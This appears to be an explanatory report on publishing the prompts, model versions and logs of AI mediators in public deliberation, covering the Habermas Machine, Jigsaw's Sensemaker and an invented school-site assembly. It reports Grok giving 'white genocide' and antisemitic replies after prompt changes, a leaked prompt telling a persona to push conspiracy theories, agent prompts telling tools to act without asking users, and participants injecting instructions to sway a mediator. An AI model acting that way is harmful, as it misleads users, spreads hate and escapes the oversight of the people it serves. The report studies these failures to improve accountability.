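# Publishing the prompts, model versions and logs of AI-assisted deliberation

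## How an AI mediator works and what can be published about it

An AI mediator is an AI system that summarises what the members of a group have said, drafts statements for them, or words the options they will vote on. Researchers, a county government and a polling organisation have tried such systems, mainly because reading by hand is slow. A public consultation can bring in thousands of comments, and an assembly that wants a joint text has to merge every member's version. The systems use large language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to continue a passage word by word.

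Any mediator, human or AI, has to frame an issue by choosing which aspect a statement or option puts first and how to word it. A statement about a new road can accurately open with journey times, the cost or the houses in its path. Whoever runs an AI mediator can influence framing through instructions and settings that participants never see. One proposed safeguard is to publish those instructions and settings, along with the exact model and every draft. How much that would help depends on where in the process the framing choices are made.

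### The Habermas Machine, step by step

Google DeepMind built the Habermas Machine as an experiment and named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) described it in *Science*. Its language model, Chinchilla, from 2022, is long out of date, but later proposals still start from the machine's design.

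A group of about five people receives a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each person has five minutes to write an opinion of 10 to 200 words in private. Participants never talk to each other. The design copies caucus mediation, in which a mediator sees each party separately and then proposes something they might all accept.

Whoever wrote the question has already made a framing decision by this point. The researchers wrote 175 seed questions, had a language model generate 10,000 similar ones, and vetted the output for safety, clarity and the likelihood of dividing opinion. One of the resulting questions was whether the National Health Service should be privatised. Asking how to shorten its waiting lists would have led to a different discussion.

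The opinions then go to a generative model, which writes sixteen candidate group statements. DeepMind had fine-tuned this model (trained it further) on earlier group statements that participants had rated highly. Its prompt and those examples therefore each partly determine what it tends to put first. The examples reflect the tastes of the 2,473 people in the training rounds and the researchers' decision about which ratings counted as good.

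A second and much smaller model, the reward model, scores the candidates. For each participant and each candidate it outputs a number for how far that person, given the opinion they wrote, is likely to agree. DeepMind trained it on real rankings, split into pairs, using a standard statistical model of choice known as Bradley-Terry. Under that model the probability that a person prefers statement A to statement B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

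P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. Sorting the sixteen scores produces a predicted ballot for each participant. The discretion at this step lies in the target. DeepMind chose predicted agreement, and a team that rewarded coverage of minority arguments would get different winners from the same candidates. (How much the scores explain about a particular choice is a harder matter.)

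The Schulze method, a voting rule, then combines the predicted ballots by comparing the candidates two at a time. A candidate that beats every other one wins. If none does because the wins form a cycle, the rule compares the strongest chains of pairwise wins. Tessler and colleagues wanted a rule under which near-copies do not split the vote, so that a framing does not lose merely because the model wrote it six times. However, a framing that appears in none of the sixteen candidates cannot win, and no participant would know that it was missing.

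In the experiments, the system repeated this procedure to produce several statements, which the participants themselves rated and ranked. They then wrote critiques of the top-ranked statement. The generative model used these critiques, the original opinions and the first winner to write new candidates, which went through the same selection. Participants ranked the revised statements, then chose between the initial winner and the revised one. The whole round took about fifteen minutes per question. Participants can object to a framing in their own words only at the critique stage, although the organisers decide how many rounds there are.

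### What the study found

The experiments involved 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom. To compare the system with people, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and picked one member of each at random to act as mediator. These mediators were not professionals, but the researchers gave them some training and promised them a bonus for every statement the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. The machine's statements were longer (126 words on average against 105), but participants still endorsed them more when Tessler and colleagues controlled for length. A separate panel of 155 raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but saw no significant difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly, which is arguably the more important test for a mediator.

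Across three cohorts, participants preferred the revised statement to the initial one in 64% to 68% of cases. To test whether people simply preferred whichever statement came last, the team ran another experiment in which some revised statements came from a version of the system that had not seen the critiques. Groups still ranked the statements that used the critiques higher.

The groups also ended up less divided. The study measured agreement as the gap between the share of a group on one side of an issue and the share on the other, so an 80–20 split counts as 60 points. Mediation raised agreement by about eight points on average. In one cohort, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Agreement did not change among 372 people who read one another's opinions without mediation. By the study's own measure, the system gave minority opinions at least their proportional weight.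 These opinions made up 29% of a group on average and carried a weight of 0.29 in the initial statements and 0.36 in the revised ones.

The finding most relevant to framing comes from a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people, recruited to match the UK population. They discussed nine questions in small groups over three weekly sessions. On five of the nine, opinion shifted in a consistent direction across the groups. Agreement that Britain should try to reduce its prison population rose from 60% to 75%, and support for easier entry for asylum seekers rose from 39% to 51%. Because the separate groups all had the same mediator, the consistent shifts could mean that they had found the better argument or that the mediator had pushed them.

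Tessler and colleagues placed every statement on a scale from "no" to "yes" and tested whether groups that saw more statements on the "yes" side moved further towards yes. They found no significant relationship. That is decent evidence against a crude slant, but the test barely covers framing, because two statements can sit at the same point on the scale and open with entirely different considerations.

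### Sorting thousands of comments

Many consultations don't need a joint statement. *Habermolt* (2026), a paper on delegating deliberation to AI representatives, contrasts the Habermas Machine with Polis, an online platform that maps disagreement by grouping people according to how they vote on one another's comments. Sensemaker, a toolkit from Google's incubator Jigsaw, writes reports on this kind of data.

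Its best-known use was in Bowling Green, Kentucky, where the surrounding county expects its population to double within 25 years. Jigsaw's *How to use Google AI to Understand Large-Scale Conversation* reports that nearly 8,000 residents submitted ideas on Polis and cast over a million votes on them between 14 February and 17 March 2025. A local strategy firm, Innovation Engine, organised the consultation, and a design studio, Polygraph, ran Sensemaker and built the public report. Of the local leaders who answered a survey afterwards, 90% felt they understood the community's wishes better, and on average they estimated that the report had saved them 28 days of reading. These figures are the leaders' own assessments and don't measure how accurately the report reflected what residents wrote.

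DeepMind trained its own models for the Habermas Machine, whereas Sensemaker sends written instructions to a general-purpose model, Google's Gemini by default. According to Jigsaw's *Sensemaking Tools Documentation*, the model proposes topics and subtopics, assigns each comment to one or more of them, and summarises the themes in each subtopic. Further calls to the model condense those summaries into an overview. For the passages on common ground and differences of opinion, the software selects comments by their votes alone, ignoring any with fewer than 20 votes. The model then summarises the selected comments.

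Nobody drafts a joint position in this process, so the framing depends on the choice of headings, order and cut-offs. The overview, for instance, draws on the themes of every subtopic but not on the common-ground passages, and a separate quick summary covers only the five subtopics with the most comments. A proposal that nearly everyone voted for could be missing from the quick summary because its subtopic received few comments. The counting rule that causes this is in the code, so reading the prompts would not reveal it.

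The person running Sensemaker can also intervene more directly, by supplying a fixed list of topics in place of the ones the model finds, adding background text to the model's instructions, or switching to another model. In the version of the code that Jigsaw now shares, two settings let the operator hide chosen topics or opinions from the finished report. The operator may have innocent reasons to use them, such as removing spam, but a reader who sees only the report cannot tell what the reasons were.

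Chance also affects how comments are sorted. Jigsaw found that repeated runs put comments under the same topics about 90% of the time. Google Cloud reports about four thousand ideas from Bowling Green, so at that rate a second run might have put about four hundred of them under different topics.

### A closed school site

In an invented case, a town council has closed a primary school and asks an assembly of 60 residents, drawn by lot, to decide what to do with the site. A contractor runs the AI mediator. Members write their opinions, the mediator drafts several statements, a reward model scores them, and members critique the winning statement. The revised statement appears at the top of the ballot, above three options: build affordable homes, sell the land and spend the proceeds on local services, or convert the Victorian building into a hall and workshops.

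The members mention housing, public money and local heritage in their opinions, and the mediator may begin with any of the three. It may open with "Families on the waiting list need somewhere to live", "The council has services to pay for and a valuable piece of land" or "Four generations of the town learned to read in this building". In each case the other two considerations follow in the next sentences, and every sentence is true.

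Suppose 36 members have made up their minds: 12 for homes, 11 for a sale and 13 for conversion. The other 24 see merit in each. If 20 of those 24 go with the consideration they read first, and the remaining four split evenly between the other two options, the votes are as follows.

| Aspect put first | Homes | Sale | Conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Housing | 32 | 13 | 15 |
| Public money | 14 | 31 | 15 |
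| Local heritage | 14 | 13 | 33 |

A majority of 60 is 31, so each opening produces a different majority from the same people and facts. The example deliberately gives the first sentence a large effect, since no option starts with more than 13 firm supporters. If one option had started with 28, it would have needed only three waverers to reach a majority.

There is little evidence about how strongly order affects real online deliberation. *DELIBERATION.IO*, by Pei, Enríquez and colleagues, presents an open-source deliberation platform and reports a pilot experiment on the order in which participants read other people's comments. Participants who saw the comments closest to their own views first and the most distant ones last rated the process as more legitimate, and felt better represented by it, than those who saw the comments in random order. The pilot measured feelings about the process,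 not votes, but it suggests that an organiser can make people more content with a deliberation by reordering the comments.

If the school-site ballot opens with housing, the ballot paper alone doesn't show why. The contractor may have instructed the mediator to start with social need, or more members may have written about housing than about anything else. The model may tend to put housing first whenever the subject is land. The order may also vary by chance, and another run with the same instructions might have opened with heritage. Or a council officer may have rewritten the first sentence by hand.

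### What a full disclosure contains

Telling those explanations apart takes several different records:

- The system prompt, meaning the standing instructions that the model receives before any participant's text. An order to begin with social need would normally be here.
- The full input, which is everything the model receives in one call: the system prompt, the participants' text, any documents the software retrieved and anything else the software adds. If the contractor's program passed on only half the opinions, the system prompt would look innocent and the full input would not.
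- The model version. A model's weights are the numbers, fixed in training, that determine how it responds. A model version is one fixed set of weights under an identifier that does not later point to another set. A product name is not enough, because a company can change the weights behind it.
- The sampling settings, which govern how the model picks each next word. The model gives every possible next word a probability. The temperature sets how readily it takes an unlikely one, and the seed is the starting number for the random draws.
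- Every draft the mediator generated, whether or not participants saw it. For the school site that would include any statement that led with heritage and lost.
- The scores and the selection rule: which reward model scored the drafts, what numbers it gave, and which voting rule or cut-off turned the numbers into a choice.
- Human edits, with the name or role of the person who made each one and the text before and after.

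These make up a deliberation log when they are dated and put in order. The code that connects the steps should be published with the log, since rules such as Sensemaker's 20-vote minimum exist only in the code. An outside reviewer, someone who neither ran nor took part in the deliberation, can then use the log and code to attempt a re-run, which means repeating the mediator's work from the published materials and comparing the result with the original.

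The items are much less useful if nothing links them. *Prompts for Public-Sector LLMs Should Be Governed as Commons* (2026) points out that the usual documentation for models and datasets does not cover the prompts that public bodies use. It proposes that they store prompts as plain text with version numbers, record the reason for every change, and keep logs linking each output to the exact prompt version that produced it. If the contractor changed the school-site prompt twice during the assembly and published only the last version, the published prompt would be genuine but would not be the one that produced the earlier statements.

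### What current projects publish

Current publishing practice is uneven, and better for code than for logs. For the Habermas Machine, Tessler and colleagues released the discussion questions and the human feedback used for training and evaluation, printed prompts and a complete worked example in a supplement, and preregistered their main analyses. Their statement on data and materials does not list the weights of the two fine-tuned models. Those weights largely encode the system's standard for a good statement, so an outsider could study the design and data closely but not re-run the original mediator.

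Jigsaw has published the Sensemaker code, including how it prompts Gemini, along with a case study of Bowling Green and the code for it. The final report is public and lets readers trace many of its summaries back to the comments behind them. Before writing the overview, Sensemaker summarizes each top-level topic, but Jigsaw notes that users do not see these intermediate summaries. The public code shows the options available to an operator, such as a setting that hides a topic, but does not record which ones the operator used for a given report. Jigsaw describes the current repository as a proof of concept that is not actively maintained.

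A later project, We the People, disclosed less. Jigsaw's *Scaling Traditional Focus Groups to the Size of the Nation with AI* describes the project, which was run with the polling organisation Napolitan Institute. Over 2,500 Americans discussed freedom and equality and voted on propositions that AI had generated from their conversations. Because the AI worded the options people voted on, drafts and prompts matter more than they did in Bowling Green. Jigsaw says in its repository that replication code will be available "soon". Napolitan News Service's *A Declaration of American Ideals* (2026) publishes the outcome but marks the full tables of results as restricted.

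Administrators who use Deliberation.io decide what to disclose. Pei and colleagues released the platform under the MIT licence, which lets anyone inspect and reuse the code. Administrators write the prompts for its AI discussions. A single configuration file holds the structure of each deliberation, and researchers can share that file so others can repeat the design. The team also plans a public repository of anonymised deliberation data. The paper does not name the language model behind the AI modules. The words "open source" on a consultation's website may mean only that the platform's code is public, since an administrator can use the platform without sharing anything.

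### Participants and outside reviewers

One publication rarely serves both the people taking part in a deliberation and the people who check it afterwards, because they need different things. A Habermas Machine statement is about 126 words long, so the sixteen candidates behind each statement that participants saw total about 2,000 words, and participants saw several such statements in each of two rounds. They would not have time to read all the candidates in a fifteen-minute session in which they also had to write an opinion and a critique.

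*Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (Smith, Chopra and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 250 users of generative AI, 94 people who build it and 56 policymakers. Only 28% of the users felt that current transparency practices reflected their needs very well, compared with 53% of the builders and 49% of the policymakers. The survey covered generative AI in general, and participants in an assembly may differ from people who use a chatbot at work, but the gap is consistent with technical people designing disclosures for other technical people. The paper classes system prompts among the features people meet while using a system, and independent audits and public documentation among the features of its governance. In a deliberation, the system prompt belongs in both groups, because members need to know in plain words what the mediator has been told to put first, and a reviewer needs the exact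 text.

Participants also need to be able to act on what they learn while the wording can still change. Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, proposes letting them request alternative framings and flag any clause that misrepresents them, up to three times a round, with a higher limit for people whose views are under-represented. The proposal has not yet been tested, but its timing is right, because assembly members who first see a complete log a month after the ballot can object only to the result.

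For the school site, a member could manage with a single page before the vote. It would identify who instructs the mediator and who can still change the text, and include the instructions about emphasis and the strongest drafts that opened with money and with heritage. An outside reviewer who arrives in the spring, with weeks to study the record and no vote, needs the whole log, including the drafts no member saw, and some reason to believe that nobody has altered it.

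## What a published system prompt reveals and what it omits

The system prompt is the easiest part of a deliberation log for a newcomer to read, because it is written in ordinary language. A member of the school-site assembly needs no technical training to spot an instruction to praise one option. With more care, the same member can look for topics the mediator must avoid, how it must decide that a point is agreed, and any requirement to report minority views.

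### Two prompts for the school site

Here are two invented prompts. In the blunt one, the contractor makes no secret of the result it wants:

> Read the members' opinions about the former school and write a group statement of about 120 words. Open with the shortage of affordable homes and present housing as the natural use of the site. Mention a sale or a conversion only as an alternative. Do not discuss what the homes would cost to build.

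Anyone can find the favoured outcome in the second sentence. The ban in the last sentence is more useful to know about, because members who saw nothing about building costs in the finished statement might assume that nobody had raised them. Companies do write instructions this blunt. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* describes a leak from the website of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. One prompt instructed a character to convince users that conspiracy theories were true.

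The common-ground prompt looks much fairer:

> You are a neutral facilitator. Read the members' opinions about the former school and write a group statement of about 120 words. Give every opinion equal weight and do not favour any option. Open with the members' common ground, meaning the most widely mentioned consideration that no member disputes. Then describe where members differ.

Suppose the 60 opinions contain the following:

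| Consideration | Members who mention it | Of whom dispute it |
|---|---|---|
| Local heritage | 48 | 2 |
| Public money | 45 | 3 |
| Housing | 35 | 0 |

Two members think the old building is an eyesore, and three think the council has plenty of money already, but nobody denies that the town is short of homes. Housing is therefore the only consideration that qualifies as common ground, so the statement opens with it even though the fewest members mention it. With that opening, homes won 32 of the 60 votes in the vote worked out earlier. If the contractor deletes the words "that no member disputes", heritage comes first and conversion wins with 33.

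The words "homes", "sale" and "hall" don't appear in this prompt. The four words that decide the vote look like a safeguard for dissenters, since one objection keeps a claim out of the common ground. Which option the prompt favours depends on the opinions it is given. If one member had questioned the housing shortage and nobody had insulted the building, the same prompt would have put heritage first. A reviewer who has the prompt but not the opinions therefore can't tell which option it favoured.

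The published prompt also can't show whether the contractor chose the definition of common ground innocently. Dates help a little, because only someone who wrote or revised it after the opinions came in could have known which option it would favour. A mediator needs some definition, and every definition will favour something. Publishing it lets members argue about whether two people's dislike of a building should cancel out the views of the other 46 who mentioned it.

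Neither prompt requires the mediator to report a view that only two or three people hold. Omissions like this are harder to notice than bad sentences in the prompt, and a reviewer usually needs a checklist to find them. A model may still describe minority views well without being told to, because of how its developer trained it, so an omission doesn't prove a fault.

### What the AISPA audit found

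In *AISPA* (Artificial Intelligence System Prompt Assurance), Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) applied a checklist with eight headings to the system prompts of 88 commercial products, mostly chatbots and coding assistants. The headings are openness about being an AI, truthfulness, privacy, safe use of tools, user control, handling of unsafe requests, prevention of harm, and fairness.

The team labelled each prompt in passages, most of them single sentences. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, first proposed passages that might protect users or work against them. Six trained annotators then rejected proposals that the text did not support and could add passages the model had missed. Three experts reviewed the remaining passages and kept a "problematic" label only if all three agreed, which makes the count of problems conservative.

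The abstract gives 3,249 instructions, but the results are based on 2,420 labels attached to 1,818 distinct passages, since one passage can fall under several headings. Of those labels, 2,346 marked instructions as protective and 74 as problematic. Problematic instructions appeared in 34 of the 88 products, or 38.6%, which the abstract rounds to 40%. All but one product had at least one protective instruction, but only 21 covered all eight headings.

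Problems were most common in the user control category, where 18.2% of products had at least one. For example, prompts for coding assistants and other agents repeatedly included an instruction to carry out a plan without asking the user first. The 40% figure is not an estimate of how many AI mediators have biased prompts, because that kind of instruction has little to do with slanting a group statement and none of the 88 products is a deliberation tool.

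Lin and colleagues set aside 29 further passages, from 15 products, as ambiguous. They sorted these into four patterns:

- The AI imitates a person or dodges questions about what it is.
- The AI encourages emotional attachment, for instance because its instructions forbid it to suggest ending a conversation.
- Users can override the product's default behaviour.
- The instructions loosen the usual content rules, sometimes in political terms, such as an order to avoid "woke" answers.

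Whether these are faults depends on the product. In an ordinary chatbot, a user who overrides the defaults mostly affects their own conversation. Allowing this in a mediator would be a serious flaw, because one member could slip an instruction into an opinion and change the statement that the other 59 members receive.

One of the audit's rules limits its use for mediators. Lin and colleagues excluded what they call core logic, meaning instructions the product needs to do its job. The definition in the common-ground prompt arguably counts as core logic, since a mediator must have some rule for what to put first. An auditor following the method could therefore skip the sentence that decides the vote and label "do not favour any option" as protective.

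The evidence also has weaknesses. All the prompts came from six public collections of leaked or disclosed prompts, so products with well-guarded prompts may be missing, and the team could not confirm that companies were still using these texts. To check authenticity, they compared copies across the collections, but only 50 of the 88 prompts had a second copy, and only 22 of those overlapped by more than 70%. Lin and colleagues attribute the mismatches to differences in date, model generation and what each collector copied. For Claude Opus 4.6, one copy was 102,000 characters long and another, which included full descriptions of the model's tools, was 237,000. Anthropic's products also did best in the audit, whose first pass used an Anthropic model, although people reviewed the labels afterwards. The audit covered only the text of the prompts, so a protective instruction counted whether or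 not the model followed it.

### Grok in 2025

Problems with Grok in 2025 tested what publishing a prompt can achieve. The first came in February, before xAI had promised to publish anything. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that xAI admitted that changes to the system prompt had shielded Musk and Donald Trump from accusations of spreading misinformation, and blamed an employee who had previously worked at OpenAI.

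At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone changed the prompt of the Grok account that replies to posts on X. Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in answer to unrelated questions, including one about a picture of a dog. In a statement printed by VentureBeat, xAI said the edit was unauthorised and had bypassed its review process. The company promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, where the public could comment on every change, and to add further checks on employees' edits and a 24-hour monitoring team.

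The Decoder doubted that publishing Grok's system prompt would be enough. In tests in April, Grok had stopped naming Musk and Trump as major sources of disinformation, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suggested that xAI might have retrained the model or adjusted its output in some other way, but had no direct evidence of either. The xAI engineer Igor Babuschkin replied "Good point" when someone asked for openness about those other controls.

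Less than two months after the promise, Grok went wrong again, posting antisemitic replies, praising Hitler and at one point calling itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation. At about 11 p.m. on 7 July, the company updated an "upstream code path", meaning software that prepares material before the model receives it. The update added old instructions that xAI had meant to retire, and it stayed live for 16 hours.

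Simon Willison, a software developer who tracks system prompts, then looked for the cause in the public repository and was misled. In *55 posts tagged "system-prompts"*, he first suspected two published lines, one of which encouraged politically incorrect claims if they were "well substantiated". A few days later xAI blamed different lines. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison found that one of these, about not being afraid to offend, appeared nowhere in the published history. xAI was updating the repository by hand, and Willison urged it to publish each new prompt automatically when it went live.

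xAI had found the lines through ablation, which means removing parts of the input and checking whether the behaviour changes. It named three. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another had Grok match the tone and context of the post it was answering, and another asked it to reply "just like a human" and keep things engaging. According to xAI, these lines led Grok to put being engaging above its core values and to echo whatever users had already written in a thread, hate speech included.

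Only the line about giving offence looks alarming. The other two could appear in the instructions for a hotel booking service, and a careful reviewer might well have approved them. Like the definition of common ground, they caused harm in combination with what people had written. xAI could discover this because it had the whole input and could run the system with lines removed, but outsiders had no way to check the result.

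Ian Bicking, whom Willison quotes, thought it credulous to blame the prompt at all, since a small change of wording does not turn other companies' models into Nazis. This is a fair point about how xAI had built the model, but those three lines could still have triggered the behavior in a model that was unusually sensitive to its prompt.

Publication worked better for a smaller fault that same month. Users who asked Grok 4 for its opinion found that it sometimes searched for Musk's views first. xAI said the model reasoned that it had no opinions of its own and so looked for its maker's. The company added a line to the prompt requiring independent analysis, and Willison could link to the exact change. An AI mediator with web search might similarly look up which option the council prefers, even if nobody told it to.

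### What else reaches the model

The July instructions reached Grok by accident, but it is normal for software to add text to a system prompt. In *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*, Willison (2026) describes asking Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 about a tool for ending abusive conversations. The published prompt did not mention the tool, yet the model's reply included detailed rules for using it. According to the reply, these rules came from separate blocks of text that the software adds depending on which features a user has switched on.

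A model's account of its own input is weak evidence, because models sometimes make up these accounts. However, Anthropic's *System prompts* confirms that, for current models, the company publishes only one version of the core prompt, which is used in some chats with web search turned off. Other chats use unpublished versions.

A model's provider can also add text to what a contractor's program sends. In August 2025 Willison asked GPT-5 for the date through OpenAI's API, which developers use to build their own products. The model answered correctly even when he supplied a system prompt without the date, so the date must have been elsewhere in the input. Another user, Tommy Hughes, extracted what appears to be the hidden text, which included a default level of detail of 3 on a scale from 1 to 10. Willison thought the extract was probably accurate but could not confirm it.

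A contractor could therefore publish its own prompt word for word and still not know the full input. For the school site, a hidden preference for brevity might lead the mediator to cut the second and third considerations to a few words each or drop them, and nothing in the contractor's prompt would explain why.

System prompts may also become less informative as models improve. The Decoder's *Anthropic says it cut 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt* describes a 2026 change to Anthropic's coding tool. Tariq Shihipar, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, said that its newest models work better with fewer instructions and that the company now tries to steer them through context instead of fixed rules. If designers of mediators do the same, the background documents will matter more. A four-page council briefing on the housing waiting list, placed in the input without comment, could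 have much the same effect as the order to open with housing.

The contractor can at least save everything its program sends in each call. It can also ask the model's supplier what the supplier adds, and publish the answer, even if it is a refusal.

### Which companies publish their prompts

Among the large AI companies, Anthropic keeps the fullest public record of system prompts for chat products, going back to 2024. Willison converted this archive into a series of files so that successive versions are easy to compare. The Fable 5.1 prompt had a long new section against reproducing song lyrics, added within days of the news that two music publishers were suing Anthropic. An automated summary of the changes also listed deletions, including rules against thanking people for getting in touch or inviting them to keep talking. A reader who has only the latest prompt cannot know that a deleted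 rule existed.

xAI, now called SpaceXAI, seems to have let its promise lapse for chat. In September 2026, SpaceXAI's GitHub page showed that the repository of Grok's chat prompts had last changed on 18 November 2025, although the company had updated other repositories that same month. It had released two new models in the meantime, Grok 4.5 in July, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported, and Grok 4.6 in August, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026). The new models may use the old prompts, but the public has no way to tell. The company does still publish some instructions. Willison found the main prompts for Grok Build, its coding tool, in the code that it released in July 2026.

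Most other companies don't publish the system prompts for their chat products. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found no published prompts for the leading systems of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba. OpenAI, like SpaceXAI, makes an exception for coding tools. Its public instructions for Codex include a rule against mentioning goblins when they are irrelevant. If a model's weights can be downloaded, whoever hosts the model can set the system prompt, as the Future of Life Institute noted of DeepSeek. A contractor that ran such a model on its own machines could record everything that went into it.

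Even a well-maintained public prompt may be for a different product from the one in use. *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (Chan, 2026) compares two prompts that xAI published for Grok 4. The chat prompt included an instruction to take a non-partisan view in response to questions meant to force a partisan answer, but the API prompt did not. Contractors usually build on an API, so a council that relied on the chat prompt would be reading rules that did not apply to its mediator.

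### The case for secrecy

Lin and colleagues accept that developers have some legitimate reasons to keep prompts private. Publishing a prompt helps people write text that overrides it and reveals the developer's design work to competitors.

Participants in a deliberation could game a published prompt, because everything they write goes into the model's input. A member who reads the common-ground prompt learns that a single objection disqualifies a consideration. Someone who wants the hall could then remove housing from the top of the statement by writing one sentence that doubts the shortage of homes. But a rule that one person can exploit so easily is a bad rule, and publishing it early gives members a chance to replace it, perhaps with one that requires ten objections. If some risk remains, the contractor can give an outsider a dated copy of the prompt before participants submit their opinions,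 then publish it after submissions close and before the vote.

Secret prompts also tend to become public. Lin and colleagues took much of their sample from leaks, and Grok's website exposed the prompts for its characters. People with the skill and motive to exploit a prompt are the most likely to find a leaked copy, while ordinary members don't see one.

The trade-secret argument is stronger for some companies than for others. Anthropic publishes its core chat prompt, and xAI released Grok's under a licence that lets anyone reuse it, so neither can have regarded that text as central to its business. A small contractor may have little to sell except its instructions for another company's model. It could lose future work by publishing them, and a council that wants disclosure may have to pay more for it.

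Lin and colleagues propose a compromise in which developers would submit their prompts to independent auditors for confidential review before launch. Prompts that met the standard could earn a public certificate, and developers whose prompts failed would receive a report on what to fix. In a related arrangement, companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI give the EU's AI Office the system prompts for their most capable models. The code's transparency chapter requires recipients of model documentation to protect trade secrets (European Commission, *Codice di condotta per l'uso dell'IA per finalità generali*, 2025).

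Confidential review lets an independent reviewer read a prompt without revealing it to competitors or to participants who might game it. But a single review before launch would have missed both the May and July failures at xAI, because in May someone bypassed the company's checks on a live product, and in July the harmful instructions came from other software. Chan suggests that the AI Office ask companies whether the prompts they submitted are up to date, compare them with leaked copies, and request records of how they prevent unauthorised changes. Those checks would help with a company's own products, but Chan doubts that the code covers prompts written by outside developers who build on a company's model, such as the school-site contractor.

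With only a certificate, members would also not know how the mediator defines common ground. An auditor can confirm that the definition is lawful and contains no deception, but the assembly should decide whether two objections should outweigh 46 supporters. Confidential review may well be a sensible compromise for a commercial chatbot, but the school-site contractor has a much weaker case for hiding a paragraph of instructions from the 60 people who are about to vote on the statement it produced.

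## What the model version reveals and what stays hidden in the weights

Even if a contractor published everything its program sent, including the system prompt, the school-site statement would still depend on which model received it. A name such as "ChatGPT" or "Gemini" identifies the supplier but not the weights.

### Names that point to new weights

Companies usually sell access to a model under two kinds of name. A snapshot identifier refers to a single model version, while an alias, such as "gpt-5", sends requests to whichever snapshot the company currently prefers. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) compared what nine providers disclose. All nine offered versioned identifiers, but only five documented an identifier that customers could hold fixed, and only two published a list of which snapshot each alias pointed to. DeepSeek's alias deepseek-chat kept its name for nineteen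 months while the model behind it went through ten documented releases.

If an assembly meets more than once and its contractor uses a model alias, the provider could redirect that alias to a different model between sessions. One model would then have written the first statement and another the revision, but the log would show the same name for both. A contractor that pasted opinions into a public chatbot would leave an even vaguer record. Seven of the nine companies run a chatbot as well as an API, and none of them discloses which snapshot the chatbot is using at a given time.

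A model's behaviour can change substantially while its name stays the same. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a study in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same API name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. Some changes are accidental. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) cites Anthropic's report on three bugs that affected Claude Sonnet 4 in 2025. Routing errors affected up to 16% of requests, although nothing in the API had changed.

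Many contractors buy access from a hosting company instead of the model's developer, and the host may serve an altered copy. Quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer digits, makes a model cheaper to run and can slightly change what it writes. Of the seven hosts that Abraham and Bucknall examined, only Together AI disclosed the precision of each model's weights. Microsoft's Azure adds a default content filter that OpenAI's own API lacks, so GPT-5 can behave differently on the two services.

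Unofficial resellers are a greater risk. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found 17 of them in use across 187 research papers. They tested 24 endpoints (addresses that programs send requests to) at three of these services, and 11 failed an identity check. On a set of medical questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through Google and about 37% through the resellers. The checks are probabilistic and do not show what the resellers intended. A council's contractor would have little reason to use such a service, but a subcontractor might use one to save money.

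### What to record, and what happens after retirement

A useful entry in the deliberation log therefore needs more than a name. It should contain:

- the snapshot identifier, copied from the provider's response to each call and not only from the contractor's settings
- the company that ran the model, and when
- the precision of the weights and any filter the host added, or a note that the host would not say
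- for downloadable weights, a hash of the files, which is a short string computed from their contents that changes if anyone alters even one weight.

The reward model needs its own entry. The identifier doesn't have to include a date. Since its Claude 4.6 generation, Anthropic has used undated names for fixed snapshots. The host Replicate labels every deployment with a hash and keeps old versions available, so the practice is feasible. With most closed models, though, readers have to trust the provider that the identifier is accurate, and proving which model ran requires special hardware.

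Even a perfect identifier is less useful once the provider retires the model. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, while Amazon's Bedrock service listed it until 10 September. That summer, a reviewer of the school-site vote could still have used the model through Amazon, perhaps with different surrounding software. By October, neither service would have offered it, so the reviewer could have read the log but not tested how the model would have responded to a different prompt. xAI ran that kind of test when it traced Grok's July failure.

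If a model's weights are downloadable, the contractor can store a copy with an archive or university, and a reviewer can run it years later on suitable machines. Reviewers can also compare a hosted model against the copy to check what the host served.

Someone who has only a model's weights cannot confirm that the developer trained it as described. Hatta (2026), in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, points out that the weights depend on the training data, code, random numbers, software and hardware. Reading the weights does not help, because they are billions of unlabelled numbers. Even the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI requires only a detailed description of the training data, not the data itself.

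### Tests for a substituted model

A reviewer who doubts the identifier can compare the service's answers with those of a reference copy of the model that the reviewer trusts. Comparing how often each gives each answer works better than looking for identical text, which fails because outputs vary between runs and machines. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, looked for exact matches on 100 prompts, with each model set to pick its most likely next word every time. The services' outputs never exactly matched those of a local copy.

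*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) used 25 prompts, each a Wikipedia passage to continue, and collected an average of ten answers per prompt from each of the two models being compared. The test compares answers in pairs and counts the positions where the text matches. If answers match more within each set than between the two sets, the models probably differ. Shuffling answers between the sets shows how large a gap chance alone would produce.

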